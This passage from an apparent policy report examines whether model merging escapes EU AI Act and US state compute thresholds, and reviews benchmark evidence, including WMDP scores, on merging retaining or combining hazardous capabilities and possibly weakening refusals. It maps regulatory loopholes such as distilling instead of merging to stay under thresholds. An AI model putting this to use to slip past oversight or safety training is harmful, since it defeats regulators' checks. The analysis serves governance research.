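3. A merge can significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.
4. Therefore a significant change can occur without meeting the criterion.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and they are not equally secure.

Paragraph 63 makes clear that the criterion measures the compute used for the modification. The only real doubt is whether "the modification" could include the fine-tuning that produced the parent models. Paragraph 121 counts such compute toward a model's cumulative total, but the Commission does not apply that paragraph to the one-third criterion. The people who fine-tuned the parent models are also usually strangers to the person who merges them, so it would be odd to count their work as part of that person's modification.

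The evidence is equally strong that merging takes little compute when the parents share an architecture. Merging takes more compute when their designs differ, because such parents usually need training first. A developer may also fine-tune a merged model afterwards. Both kinds of training count as usual, but they would have to use trillions of tokens to reach the trigger for a model like the one above.

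The main doubt is whether a merge can change a model significantly. The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is mixed. Hitit and colleagues measured gains of about one percentage point, which few people would call significant. But the merges of specialists that Wang and colleagues tested often kept most of each specialist's performance. A mathematics model that acquires most of a coding model's skill this way has gained a substantial ability, and a user would notice the difference.

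The size of the change depends on which model the merged model is compared with. Compared with the mathematics parent, it has gained coding. Compared with the base model, it has gained both skills, but other people had already added each of them by fine-tuning, and the merge only combined them. The Commission does not say which comparison it would make. It also does not say that a significant change must be an improvement. Two of the methods that Hitit and colleagues tested made the models worse, and on a literal reading such a merge could count as a significant change in capabilities, although regulators are unlikely to be concerned about a model that has become worse at everything.

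This evidence supports the premise well for ordinary capabilities, at least when a merged model is compared with a single parent. The premise needs separate evidence for systemic risk, which depends on how merging affects hazardous capabilities and safeguards. Benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge don't measure either.

In paragraph 65, the Commission argues that a modification above the one-third threshold can be expected to change a model significantly. It does not argue that a smaller modification will leave the model much the same, so its reasoning is consistent with a merge that uses little compute but changes the model significantly.

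Fine-tuning, like merging, can change a model a great deal with little compute. A typical fine-tuning run uses less than a thirtieth of the compute that would trigger the rule, and the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite suggest that it can still greatly improve a model. Regulators could cover more fine-tuning by lowering the fraction. At 1 per cent, for instance, the rule would apply to the larger runs and leave out the small ones. No fraction would work this way for merging, because any limit low enough to cover a merge would also cover every fine-tuning run.

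### Could the Commission still act case by case?

The one-third figure in paragraph 63 can be read as only a convenient indicator of significant change, which is the test under paragraph 62. On this reading, the Commission could treat whoever merged a model as its provider if it found that the merged model's capabilities or risks had changed significantly, however little compute they used. Paragraph 9 supports this reading, as it says that a case-by-case assessment "will always be necessary".

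The Commission's other indicative criterion is the 10^23 FLOP figure for general-purpose models. Paragraph 20 lets an unusually versatile model count as general-purpose even below that figure. If "indicative" means the same thing in the one-third rule, a significant change below one third should count as well.

Other parts of the text fit this reading less well. The Commission spelled out exceptions to one criterion in paragraph 20, but none to the criterion for modifiers. In paragraph 67 it predicts that more modifiers will become providers "as the compute used to modify models increases", which makes sense only if compute largely determines who becomes a provider. Its footnotes on the duty to notify also leave out significant changes that don't cross a compute threshold. They list only two events that currently trigger notification: a model's total compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or a modification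 of a model with high-impact capabilities passes the one-third threshold.

The European Commission's FAQ is more restrictive still. It says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. Read literally, this turns a sign of significant change into a requirement for it, and a merge could never make the modifier a provider. But the FAQ also repeats that a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary, which is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold. The most natural explanation is that the FAQ simplifies the rule for a general audience, in which case the guidelines should prevail where the two differ. Neither text is binding, however, so it remains unsettled whether a merge can qualify.

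Commentators also differ on whether one third is a presumption or a fixed threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on a law firm's blog, describes significant change as a case-by-case question and says the Commission will generally presume it at the one-third mark. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, from another law firm, also distinguishes the test of significant change from the one-third criterion. By contrast, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a trade-press report, says modifiers come under the rules only if they used more than a third. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* also presents one third as a plain threshold, and lists the fallback figures as if they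 applied to everyone.

The case-by-case reading fits the text better, because paragraph 62 would otherwise have no effect. In practice it may not achieve much. The Commission chose compute so that modifiers could check their position easily, and a person who merges models will do the calculation, find the result trillions of times too small, and stop there. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, and it would struggle to show that someone was negligent for relying on its own FAQ. It may not start with a fine anyway. CADE Project reports that the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and plans to keep its formal powers for cases where those fail. That approach works better with a few large developers than with thousands of anonymous accounts on a public repository.

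Someone would also have to discover the change. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ calls for a modifier below the one-third mark to test the modified model, and testing is the expensive part of merging. Unless the modifier tests it voluntarily, the Commission will probably learn of a significant change only from outside researchers, companies that use the model, or an incident.

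## Rules that count a model's total compute

The one-third rule compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used to train the original model. A regulator could instead add up all the compute behind the finished model, including what other people used to train its parent models. A merged model would then have a large total, even though merging itself takes almost no compute. The AI Act already uses such a total to decide which models belong in its upper tier.

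### Cumulative compute in the AI Act

Article 51(2) applies its 10^25 FLOP threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation used for" a general-purpose model's training. Under Recital 111, this total covers every activity intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning.

The recital alone would leave some doubt about whether a merged model's total includes the compute used to train its parents. A team that fine-tunes a model on legal texts intends to improve its own model, not one that a stranger later makes from it. Paragraph 121 of the European Commission's guidelines removes most of this doubt by counting the compute behind the parents' weights. But it gives no method for counting that compute when the parents share a base model, as they do in most merges.

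### Three teams and one base

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases the weights. Three teams download it, and each fine-tunes its copy with 1 × 10^24 FLOP, one for law, one for coding and one for chemistry. Each team has used 12.5 per cent of the base model's compute, well short of a third. Each fine-tuned model's total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold for the upper tier. Somebody then merges the three models.

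If the count includes all the distinct compute behind the merged model, the result is

fine-tuning share = (3 × 10^24) / (8 × 10^24) = 37.5 per cent

total = 8 × 10^24 + 3 × (1 × 10^24) = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

and both figures are over the line. Two other ways of counting give very different results.

| What the count includes | Change as a share of the base | Total (FLOP) | Above one third? | Above 10^25? |
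|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the merging step, added to one parent | almost 0 | 9 × 10^24 | no | no |
| The base once, plus each team's fine-tuning | 37.5% | 1.1 × 10^25 | yes | yes |
| The full compute of every parent | 37.5% | 2.7 × 10^25 | yes | yes |

The last count is hard to defend because it includes the base's training run three times, which adds 1.6 × 10^25 operations that nobody performed. Article 51(2) refers to computation used for training, and the developer trained the base only once. The first count conflicts with paragraph 121, which would make little sense if the parents' fine-tuning didn't matter.

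Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give the clearest support for counting the base once, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Their proposed guidance on measurement would count a merged model's compute by "unique contributions". The developer counts the shared base once and adds the separate compute of each specialised model. When a developer averages checkpoints from a single training run, only the extra compute between checkpoints counts. This method gives 1.1 × 10^25 for the three teams. The study does not represent the Commission's official position, so the question is still open in the official text.

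A total of 1.1 × 10^25 is also only 10 per cent above the threshold, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. If the person merging the models estimates in good faith that the total is 9 × 10^24, the true figure is 22 per cent higher, so the estimate is acceptable and puts the model in the lower tier. Errors of this size are likely if the three teams have not published how much data they used. The fallback figures in the guidelines apply only to the one-third calculation, not to a parent's share of a cumulative total.

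### The same weights, different duties

Counting total compute helps determine which models are in the upper tier, but not who has to carry out the duties. In the three-team case, that depends on who the teams work for.

If everyone who did the three runs works for the base model's developer, the runs and the merge are part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer therefore adds the runs' compute to the base model's and has to notify the Commission.

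The teams might instead belong to another company that downloaded the base. That company has used 37.5 per cent of the base's compute, in three runs of 12.5 per cent each. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note on modified models, points out that the guidelines do not say whether a modifier's successive changes add up. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, because Recital 111 and the guidelines both treat compute as cumulative. This is sensible, because a company could otherwise avoid the one-third rule by splitting a large modification into smaller ones. However, Orrick is addressing changes made over time, while these three runs are parallel and are combined only in the merge.

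In the third version, the teams are strangers to one another and to the person who merges their models. The merged model's total compute is still 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities should apply. But the person who merged the models used almost no compute and would probably not become the provider under the one-third rule. The base model's developer released a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and had no part in what followed. A model could therefore belong in the upper tier with no one clearly required to evaluate it. The Commission's April 2025 draft included a provision for modified models whose combined compute passed 10^25 FLOP, but it would have helped only if the strangers' fine-tuning counted as part of the modification.

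### How much of the gap a total count closes

The three-team case works because its base is already close to the threshold and its fine-tuning runs are unusually large. Let B be the base's training compute, N the number of parents, and f the fraction of B that each team spends on fine-tuning. The merged model then has a total of B × (1 + N × f). It passes 10^25 FLOP, while every parent stays at or below it, only if

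10^25 / (1 + N × f) < B ≤ 10^25 / (1 + f)

With three parents and f at 12.5 per cent, B must be between about 7.3 × 10^24 and 8.9 × 10^24. If each team spends a more typical 1 per cent, B must be between 9.71 × 10^24 and 9.90 × 10^24, a range so narrow that very few base models will fall in it.

Counting total compute makes practically no difference for smaller models. The 8-billion-weight model used earlier to illustrate the one-third rule took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If each fine-tuned version used 1 per cent of that, it would take a merge of about 1,300 of them to reach 10^25 FLOP. Most open models that hobbyists merge are this size or smaller. A rule that counts total compute therefore covers merges of models near or already above the threshold, but not the great majority of merges.

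A total count can also overstate a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues warn that when a developer merges two independently trained models, their compute adds up but their capabilities do not increase in proportion. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the two started from different random weights, plain averaging would usually produce a model that barely works, even though its total compute exceeds the threshold. The provider could contest the presumption by showing that the model is weak, which would take some paperwork. Erben and colleagues are more concerned that such a rule would discourage companies from merging parallel branches of a training run, which is standard practice at some of them. They ask regulators to issue specific guidance on this.

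Two other recommendations from Erben and colleagues would make the total count less useful against merging. The first would let developers leave a group of techniques out of their detailed accounts if the group uses less than 20 per cent of all training compute, unless the regulator asks for the figures. Developers would have to include the three teams' fine-tuning, which is 27 per cent of the merged model's total, but could leave out three runs of 1 per cent each, which would make up about 3 per cent. The second would raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because Erben and colleagues think 10^25 captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Both proposals would save regulators a lot of work on large developers, but the three-team merge would be far below the new threshold.

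The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, but it has to notice the model first. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expects the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials with limited resources a definite cutoff. He thinks regulators have implicitly relied on being able to watch a small group of leading companies. Many people who publish merges are outside that group.

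### A different count for distillation

The Commission treats merging more strictly than distillation. Under paragraph 122, a developer who trains a student model on a teacher's answers need not count the compute that went into the teacher, but must count the compute used to generate the answers unless the resulting data is publicly accessible.

Suppose the person in the three-team case collects answers from all three models and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base on them instead of merging the models, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP across the two steps. The new model's total is 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which keeps it in the lower tier. The merged model's total is higher, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even though merging takes the person far less compute. The new model might have much the same skills in law, coding and chemistry as the merged one.

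The exclusion has a practical basis, because a lot of text on the internet now comes from language models and developers who train on it often can't tell which ones. The weights that went into a merge are much easier to trace. But a total count that includes merging and not distillation gives developers close to the threshold a reason to distill instead, so they could still avoid crossing it.

### State laws in the United States

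California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have created a separate category for modified models, but the governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, set out the bill's definitions. A "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars. A fine-tuned version of a covered model became a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than 10 million dollars.

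That limit was a fixed number of operations, whereas the Commission's is one third of the original model's compute. It would have been about 30 per cent of the original compute for a model just above 10^26 operations, close to the Commission's one third, but only 3 per cent for a model of 10^27 operations. The rule would therefore have become stricter for modifiers as models grew.

The bill still applied to changes below the limit. They produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Merging adjusts the weights but uses no data, so a merge of covered models would most naturally have counted as a post-training modification unrelated to fine-tuning. The bill would then have covered the merged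 model however little compute the merge took. The person who made it would not have become its developer, because the bill reserved that role for whoever trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the limit.

This suited merging better than a compute trigger did, but only when the parent models were already covered. Suppose the three-team case were ten times larger. The base would have used 8 × 10^25 operations and each fine-tuned model 9 × 10^25, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 counting the base once. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as ignoring fine-tuning unless the starting model was already covered. On that reading, the bill would not have covered the base, the three fine-tuned models, or the merged model.

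In his veto message, the governor questioned whether the state should decide which models to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by evaluating a system's actual risks. California then adopted a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. This is a total count, much like the one in Article 51(2).

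However, SB 53 counts the modifications that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. In the enlarged three-team case, the person merging the models applies only the merge, and others did all the fine-tuning. On a narrow reading, the total stays below 10^26. A broader reading would include all the compute used to produce the weights, as paragraph 121 of the European guidelines does, but the California law has no comparable passage on merging. The law also defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold, and it is doubtful that averaging finished weights counts as training. Even if a court accepted the broader reading, the law's most demanding duties would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which very few people who publish merged models would have.

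The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than 5 million dollars, even if the new model's training compute was below the main threshold. It had no equivalent provision for merging, and a similar minimum cost would have excluded merges anyway. The state has since amended the act.

### Earlier work on compute loopholes

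Lawyers and researchers had noticed loopholes in compute thresholds before the Commission published its guidelines, but they wrote mostly about techniques other than merging. One exception is Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick written while SB 1047 was still a bill. Harned says merging might make a model's training compute even harder to determine, but he does not suggest how to count it. He describes merging as using evolutionary algorithms to produce a model greater than the sum of its parts. This fits some merges, but in the ordinary kind a person picks the recipe and the gains are small.

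Harned pays more attention to another way of combining models, mixture of agents, in which language models read one another's answers before they reply. Researchers combined six open models this way, and the combination scored higher than GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, on one automated test. Each of the six had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Because the models' weights stay separate, it is not obvious that they form a single model whose compute a regulator could add up.

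Pistillo and Villalobos examine four techniques in detail: fine-tuning, model reuse (which includes distillation), model expansion, and using more compute when the model answers. Merging is not one of them, but some of their proposals can be tried on merging.

For fine-tuning, they want to separate ordinary adaptation from what is really a second round of training. They look for the smallest increase in compute that has a detectable effect on general ability. In data from an earlier study of scaling laws, random variation in the loss was about 1 per cent, so they require a fall of 2 per cent before they treat an improvement as real. The compute this takes is

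0.98^(−1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original amount, an increase of 14.4 per cent. They round this up to 15 per cent and recommend that the United States count fine-tuning above that level, whether the developer does it in one run or several. They addressed this advice to Executive Order 14110, the federal order with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, as Caputo notes.

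The 15 per cent threshold is less than half the Commission's figure, but each team in the three-team case would still be below it at 12.5 per cent. Together the teams would be well above it. Pistillo and Villalobos want to add up separate rounds of fine-tuning, but they don't discuss rounds by unrelated people on separate copies of a model. The calculation also assumes that the extra compute improves the model in the same way as more pre-training would. They acknowledge in a footnote that some methods have greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, so a modification below the 15 per cent threshold can still greatly improve a model.

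They suggest two ways to cover distilled models. Regulators could cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or they could lower the threshold to reflect the compute that distillation saves. They estimate the saving at up to tenfold, which would put the European threshold at 10^24 FLOP for distilled models. The first rule could easily be extended to merging, so that a merged model is covered if any of its parents is. Counting total compute has the same effect, since the merged model's total includes the parent's compute. In the three-team merge, every parent is below the threshold, so neither rule would cover the merged model on account of any single parent.

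The second version would be harder to apply because it needs an estimate of how much training compute a typical merge replaces, and benchmark evidence is too uneven to provide one. Pistillo and Villalobos face a milder form of this problem with model expansion, where a developer adds untrained weights to a finished model and trains the enlarged version. Published compute savings range from 20 to 76 per cent, so their suggested European threshold for expanded models ranges from 5 × 10^24 down to 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

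### Compute triggers in company frameworks

AI companies have used growth in compute to decide when to retest their models. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, called for new evaluations after every twofold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy set the figure at fourfold, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since replaced these versions. Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for improvements in method, so a better technique counts as additional compute. A merge that made a model much more capable could therefore, in principle, count as an increase in effective compute, even if it used too few operations to matter in a raw count. Anthropic also set a limit of six months of accumulated fine-tuning progress, and Google DeepMind a limit of three months,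 which could prompt new tests without any large training run. But a company can apply these triggers only to models it controls, and if it releases the weights, it has no way of knowing when somebody else merges them.

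## Whether merging can add or combine hazardous capabilities

Rules based on compute miss most merges. The resulting safety risk depends on how merging affects hazardous capabilities, which are abilities to give substantial help towards severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Most of the evidence concerns harmless skills such as mathematics, coding and languages, and few studies measure hazardous knowledge directly.

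### Three different claims

Someone who worries that merging is dangerous could mean any of three things:

- **Retention:** the merged model keeps a hazardous capability that one parent already had.
- **Combination:** the merged model brings together partial capabilities that were spread over several parents.
- **New ability:** the merged model can do something that none of its parents could.

Retention is the easiest to show. A researcher gives the same test to the merged model, the parent and the base model. If the merged model does no better than the base, it has lost what the parent learned. Showing combination takes at least two tests, with each parent failing a different one. A single task that requires both skills is better still, since a model can have two skills without being able to use them together.

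A claim that merging created a new ability needs much more evidence than average scores. Suppose one parent solves problems 1 to 30 on a test of 100, the other solves 31 to 60, and the merged model solves 1 to 50. The merged model scores 50 and each parent scores 30, but the merged model solved only problems that one of its parents also solved. Researchers therefore have to compare the answers problem by problem. They should also give the parents several attempts at each problem, because a language model's answers vary from run to run.

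### Keeping what the parents learned

There is good evidence that merged models retain ordinary skills. *Superpose Task-specific Features for Model Merging* (2025) reports on three versions of Llama 2 7B that specialised in Chinese, mathematics and coding. The mathematics specialist scored 65.6 on a mathematics test and 0 on a coding test, while the coding specialist scored 17.1 on coding and 0 on mathematics. A TIES merge of the three scored 53.4 on mathematics and 12.8 on coding, and a merge by another published method scored 52.3 and 16.5. The merged models kept about 80 per cent of the mathematics score and between 75 and 96 per cent of the coding score. This is also evidence that merging can combine skills, since these two specialists each scored 0 on the other's test.

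Hitit and colleagues found even smaller losses when they merged specialist models from clearly separate fields. A merge of mathematics and medical specialists did almost as well in each field as merges of specialists from that field alone.

*ADEPT* (2025) describes merging separately trained medical and mathematical layers in Qwen3-1.7B. The merged model scored 60.80 per cent on a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 57.62 per cent for the unmodified model. This shows that some of the effect of the training remained after the merge, but not that the merged model was better than a model specialised in mathematics.

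The person merging the models can usually choose which skill to favour. *BYOL* (2026) merged a general model with a specialist in a language that has little training data. As the specialist's share grew, accuracy in that language rose and accuracy in English fell. English accuracy was highest at a specialist share of 0.3, and the average over both languages was highest at 0.6.

Merging also works on very large models. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) combined DeepSeek's V3-0324 with R1, which DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. Each has 671 billion weights. Every merge they tried produced a working model. One merged model took only some of its weights from R1 but roughly matched it on a mix of competition mathematics and conversation tests, with answers about 40 per cent shorter.

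As R1's share of the merge increased, general reasoning improved smoothly, but one of R1's behaviours, marking the point where its reasoning ends, appeared abruptly at a share of about 50 per cent. A safety test of one merge may therefore be a poor guide to another merge of the same two parents in slightly different proportions.

Merging may lose facts more easily than skills, which matters because some hazardous capabilities depend on specific knowledge. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which several contributors separately taught a model different facts. With two contributors and a method that kept each change to the weights within narrow limits, the merged model recalled 86.6 per cent of the facts. With four, it lost the facts from the smallest contributors.

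Without those limits, the results were much worse, even when two contributors changed different layers. Recall of the contributors' facts fell from 35 and 39 per cent before the merge to 23 and 15 per cent after it. Ordinary merging does not use such limits, so the 86.6 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to it.

### Two skills in one task

In *LoRA Soups*, an early test of combining capabilities, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights) for the Llama 7B model, one on mathematics and one on coding. The merged model had to solve 1,319 word problems with awkwardly large numbers by writing a short program for each. Merging the adapters took slightly more than arithmetic, because the researchers trained each adapter's share in every layer on a small sample of data.

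| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.91% |
| Coding adapter | 8.04% |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.18% |
| One adapter trained on both datasets | 18.8% |
| Merged adapters | 21.11% |

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have solved problems that neither parent could. The coding adapter added about 2.1 points to the base model's score and the mathematics adapter about 8.3. Together, then, the two could have solved at most

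5.9 + 2.1 + 8.3 = 16.3 per cent

of the problems. The merged model solved 21.1 per cent, which leaves nearly 5 per cent, or about 63 problems, that would have to be new.

This depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that each adapter still solves every problem the base model solved. If that is false, the two adapters might have solved entirely different problems, up to 14.18 + 8.04 = 22.22 per cent in total. That is more than the merged model solved, so every problem it solved could be one that an adapter had already solved. The assumption is plausible, but comparing the models' individual answers would have made it unnecessary.

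*Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference* (2025) reports a similar test, in which the mathematics adapter scored 11.75 per cent with 562 invalid programs and the coding adapter scored 7.96 per cent with 159. The best merge scored 15.69 per cent with 201. This is less than the sum of the two adapters' scores, so again the merge need not have solved any problem that neither adapter had solved alone.

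Much of the improvement may have come from more of the programs running. But valid code was not enough by itself, because a TIES merge scored 10.60 per cent, below the mathematics adapter, although it produced only 223 invalid programs. If failures to run did hold down the earlier scores, a model can score low because it cannot use knowledge it has. Testing the parents of a merge separately for hazardous capabilities could underestimate those capabilities in the same way.

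Merging has also combined language and mathematical skills successfully. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) merged an English-language mathematics model with models for other languages, using an evolutionary search to choose the recipe. On translated mathematics problems, their merged models were 10 to 20 per cent more accurate than those made with standard methods. *Model Merging* reports the same margin over both parent models.

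The latter's tests counted an answer as correct only if it was also in the target language. A mathematics model that worked out the right answer but wrote it in English would have failed, although a user could have translated the answer with a tool. The merged model was more convenient for speakers of the target language, but some of its apparent gain may have been available without merging.

### Evidence for new abilities

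Ueda, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs*, examined more closely whether a merged model can do something its parents cannot. They took three versions of Llama 3 8B, which separate groups had trained further on finance, mathematics and Japanese respectively, and scored them on 18 financial tasks. They merged each specialist with the base model, merged the two best results, then added the third.

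The base model averaged 24.88, the finance specialist 35.89 and the mathematics specialist 23.85. The best merge of the two specialists averaged 38.92, which is also higher than the roughly 36.9 from using the better specialist on each task. The margin is probably somewhat inflated, because each merge was tried at nine settings and the best result was reported.

They also examined individual answers. One question asked for the difference between a hypothetical 20 million dollars and an actual minus 46 million in a table. The finance parent misread the table and the mathematics parent wrote about unrelated companies, but the merged model found both numbers and correctly answered 66 million. On the next question, about revenue growth, the mathematics parent correctly answered 79.5 per cent, but the merged model added a nonsensical step and answered 0.81 per cent.

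Ueda and colleagues call the first case a genuine emerging ability. It fits the definition of a new ability, but a single answer from each parent is weak evidence, since either might have succeeded on a second attempt. The second case shows that merging can also remove an ability that a parent had.

Showing that merging created a new ability requires an item-by-item comparison of the merged model with the models that went into it. *A Unified Model for Cross-Domain Clone Detection via Model Merging* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for small classifiers that decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. On two test sets, the merged classifier was right on 839 and 1,758 samples that both of the specialist classifiers merged into it got wrong.

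But the task has only two answers, so whenever both specialists are wrong, any model that disagrees with them is right. A merged classifier that answered "yes" slightly more often would correct some of these errors and introduce new ones. Success on a question with many wrong answers, such as the one about the financial table, is harder to explain by chance.

### More parents and larger models

Adding specialists tends to cause more interference. When Ueda and colleagues added the Japanese specialist, the average score fell from 38.92 to 37.82 with task arithmetic and from 38.39 to 31.56 with TIES. With DARE and TIES together, where the mathematics specialist was added last, the average fell from 33.78 to 24.86, about the base model's score. When Prabhakar and colleagues combined adapters trained on three prompt formats, all the merging methods also did worse than training one adapter on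 the mixed data.

Hitit and colleagues found only small average gains, but an average can hide large changes in particular abilities. Their largest gain on a single test was about 13 per cent, on physical reasoning, from merging 12 versions of Llama 3.2 3B. The method that produced this gain lowered the same model's average by about 2.5 points. A merge that looks worse overall can therefore be much better at one ability, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the improvement if that ability were hazardous.

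Ueda and colleagues found that the similarity of the parents' weights did not predict whether a merge would beat the better parent, although more similar parents gave larger gains over the parents' average score.

Further evidence suggests that larger models merge better. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. On a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, the best merges of small Gemma 3 models were barely more accurate than the instruction-tuned versions. For the models with 12 and 27 billion weights, the gain was more than 4 percentage points.

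Part of that gain came from recovering ability lost in instruction tuning. The 12-billion-weight base model scored 42.35 per cent, its instruction-tuned version 39.82 and the best merge 44.25, so the merge beat the base by only 1.9 points. Even so, experiments on models of 7 or 8 billion weights may understate what merging can do with larger models.

### A direct measurement of hazardous knowledge

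Hu and colleagues also tested some of their merged models on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. A higher score means more hazardous knowledge. They made nine merges each of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the instruction-tuned version's share rising from 10 to 90 per cent.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Lowest merge | Highest merge |
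|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 56.2% | 56.4% | 57.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.8% | 58.4% | 60.7% | 62.5% |

The scores that Hu and colleagues report stay within a narrow range, but all nine Gemma merges and six of the nine Qwen merges scored higher than both parents. The best Gemma merge was 2.4 points above its better parent, and the best Qwen merge was 1.7 points above. Hu and colleagues describe the scores as relatively flat and conclude that merging does not release dangerous capabilities significantly beyond those of the base model.

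These differences might be noise, since Hu and colleagues give no error margins. On a test of 3,000 questions, for example, a score near 57 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. All the Gemma merges scored higher, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but only somewhat, because neighbouring merges have almost the same weights and answered the same questions. The gains are also about the same size as those on ordinary tests of knowledge, so merging may have made the models slightly better at recalling what they already knew, with no special effect on hazardous topics.

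WMDP measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. A model that can pick the right answer from a list may be unable to plan a long task or correct its mistakes. A small change in a model's WMDP score therefore does not rule out a larger change in its practical ability.

### Whether the public base model is a floor

Hu and colleagues argue that merges like theirs add no new risk:

1. The base model's weights are already public, so anyone can use them.
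2. The base model has had no safety training, so it is the least safe version available.
3. A merge of the base with its instruction-tuned version is at least as safe as the base.
4. Publishing the merge therefore exposes nobody to a risk that was not already there.

They call the public base model the "Safety Floor". This is a sensible way to think about open models because the risk of a release depends partly on what people can already download. But the third step of their argument doesn't strictly follow from the first two, and their measurements don't quite support it. Most of the merges scored slightly higher than the base on hazardous knowledge, and all nine Qwen merges did slightly worse than the base on a separate test of toxic language. The results better support the more modest claim that these merges stay close to the base.

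Knowledge is only part of what makes a model useful for causing harm. The Gemma base model scored 19 per cent on a test of following explicit instructions and 16 per cent on difficult competition mathematics. The merge with a 90 per cent share of the instruction-tuned version scored 76 and 55 per cent. A person who wants step-by-step help would get far more from the merge, even though the two models' WMDP scores are only about 2 points apart. The instruction-tuned version is equally competent, but its training may make it refuse harmful requests. If merging weakened those refusals, the merge could be more useful for harm than either parent, even if it contained no new knowledge.

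The floor argument covers only merges of a base model with its own descendant, where both parents contain much the same knowledge. It does not cover merges of two specialists that each gained knowledge the base lacks, because the merged model could have both additions while the public base has neither.

For specialists, the natural floor would be all the parents taken together. If every parent is public, anyone who can download the merge can download them too, so a merge that only retains a parent's capability gives people little they did not already have. This argument is weaker when merging combines capabilities or creates new ones. It also fails if a parent is private, for instance because someone trains a specialist at home and publishes only the merge.

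Apparently, no one has published an experiment that merged separately trained specialists and tested the result on hazardous tasks. The medical merges by Hitit and colleagues may be the nearest, but they were tested only on ordinary benchmarks. Researchers have good reasons not to create hazardous specialists for an experiment, but without such experiments nobody can currently say, from measurements, how often merging would combine hazardous capabilities or how strong the result would be.

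### Two specialists and one user

A thought experiment can at least show what such a test would have to measure. Suppose a long task has four steps, two that need skill A and two that need skill B, and succeeds only if every step does. The steps succeed or fail independently. Specialist A completes an A step 90 per cent of the time and a B step 30 per cent of the time, and specialist B's rates are the reverse. A merge of the two loses some of each skill and completes any step 80 per cent of the time.

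| What the user has | Chance per step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 90% on two steps, 30% on two | 7% |
| The merged model | 80% | 41% |
| Both specialists, always choosing the right one | 90% | 66% |
| Both specialists, choosing at random | 60% on average | 13% |

The merged model is more than five times as likely to finish the task as either specialist, so an evaluator who compared it with each specialist separately would report a large new ability. But a user who knows which specialist to ask at each step has a 66 per cent chance of finishing, and would do worse with the merged model.

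The merge helps users who cannot tell which specialist to ask. If q is the share of steps at which the user chooses correctly, the chance of completing a step with the two specialists is

0.9 × q + 0.3 × (1 − q)

This equals the merged model's 0.8 when q is five sixths, so the merge is better for anyone who chooses correctly less than about 83 per cent of the time. Those users are likely to be novices, who matter most here because an expert in both fields needs less help from a model.

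A novice could get much of the same benefit without merging, by routing each query to one of the two specialist models. A router with simple rules needs almost no training compute. A ban on merging alone would therefore not stop people from using the two skills together once both models are public.

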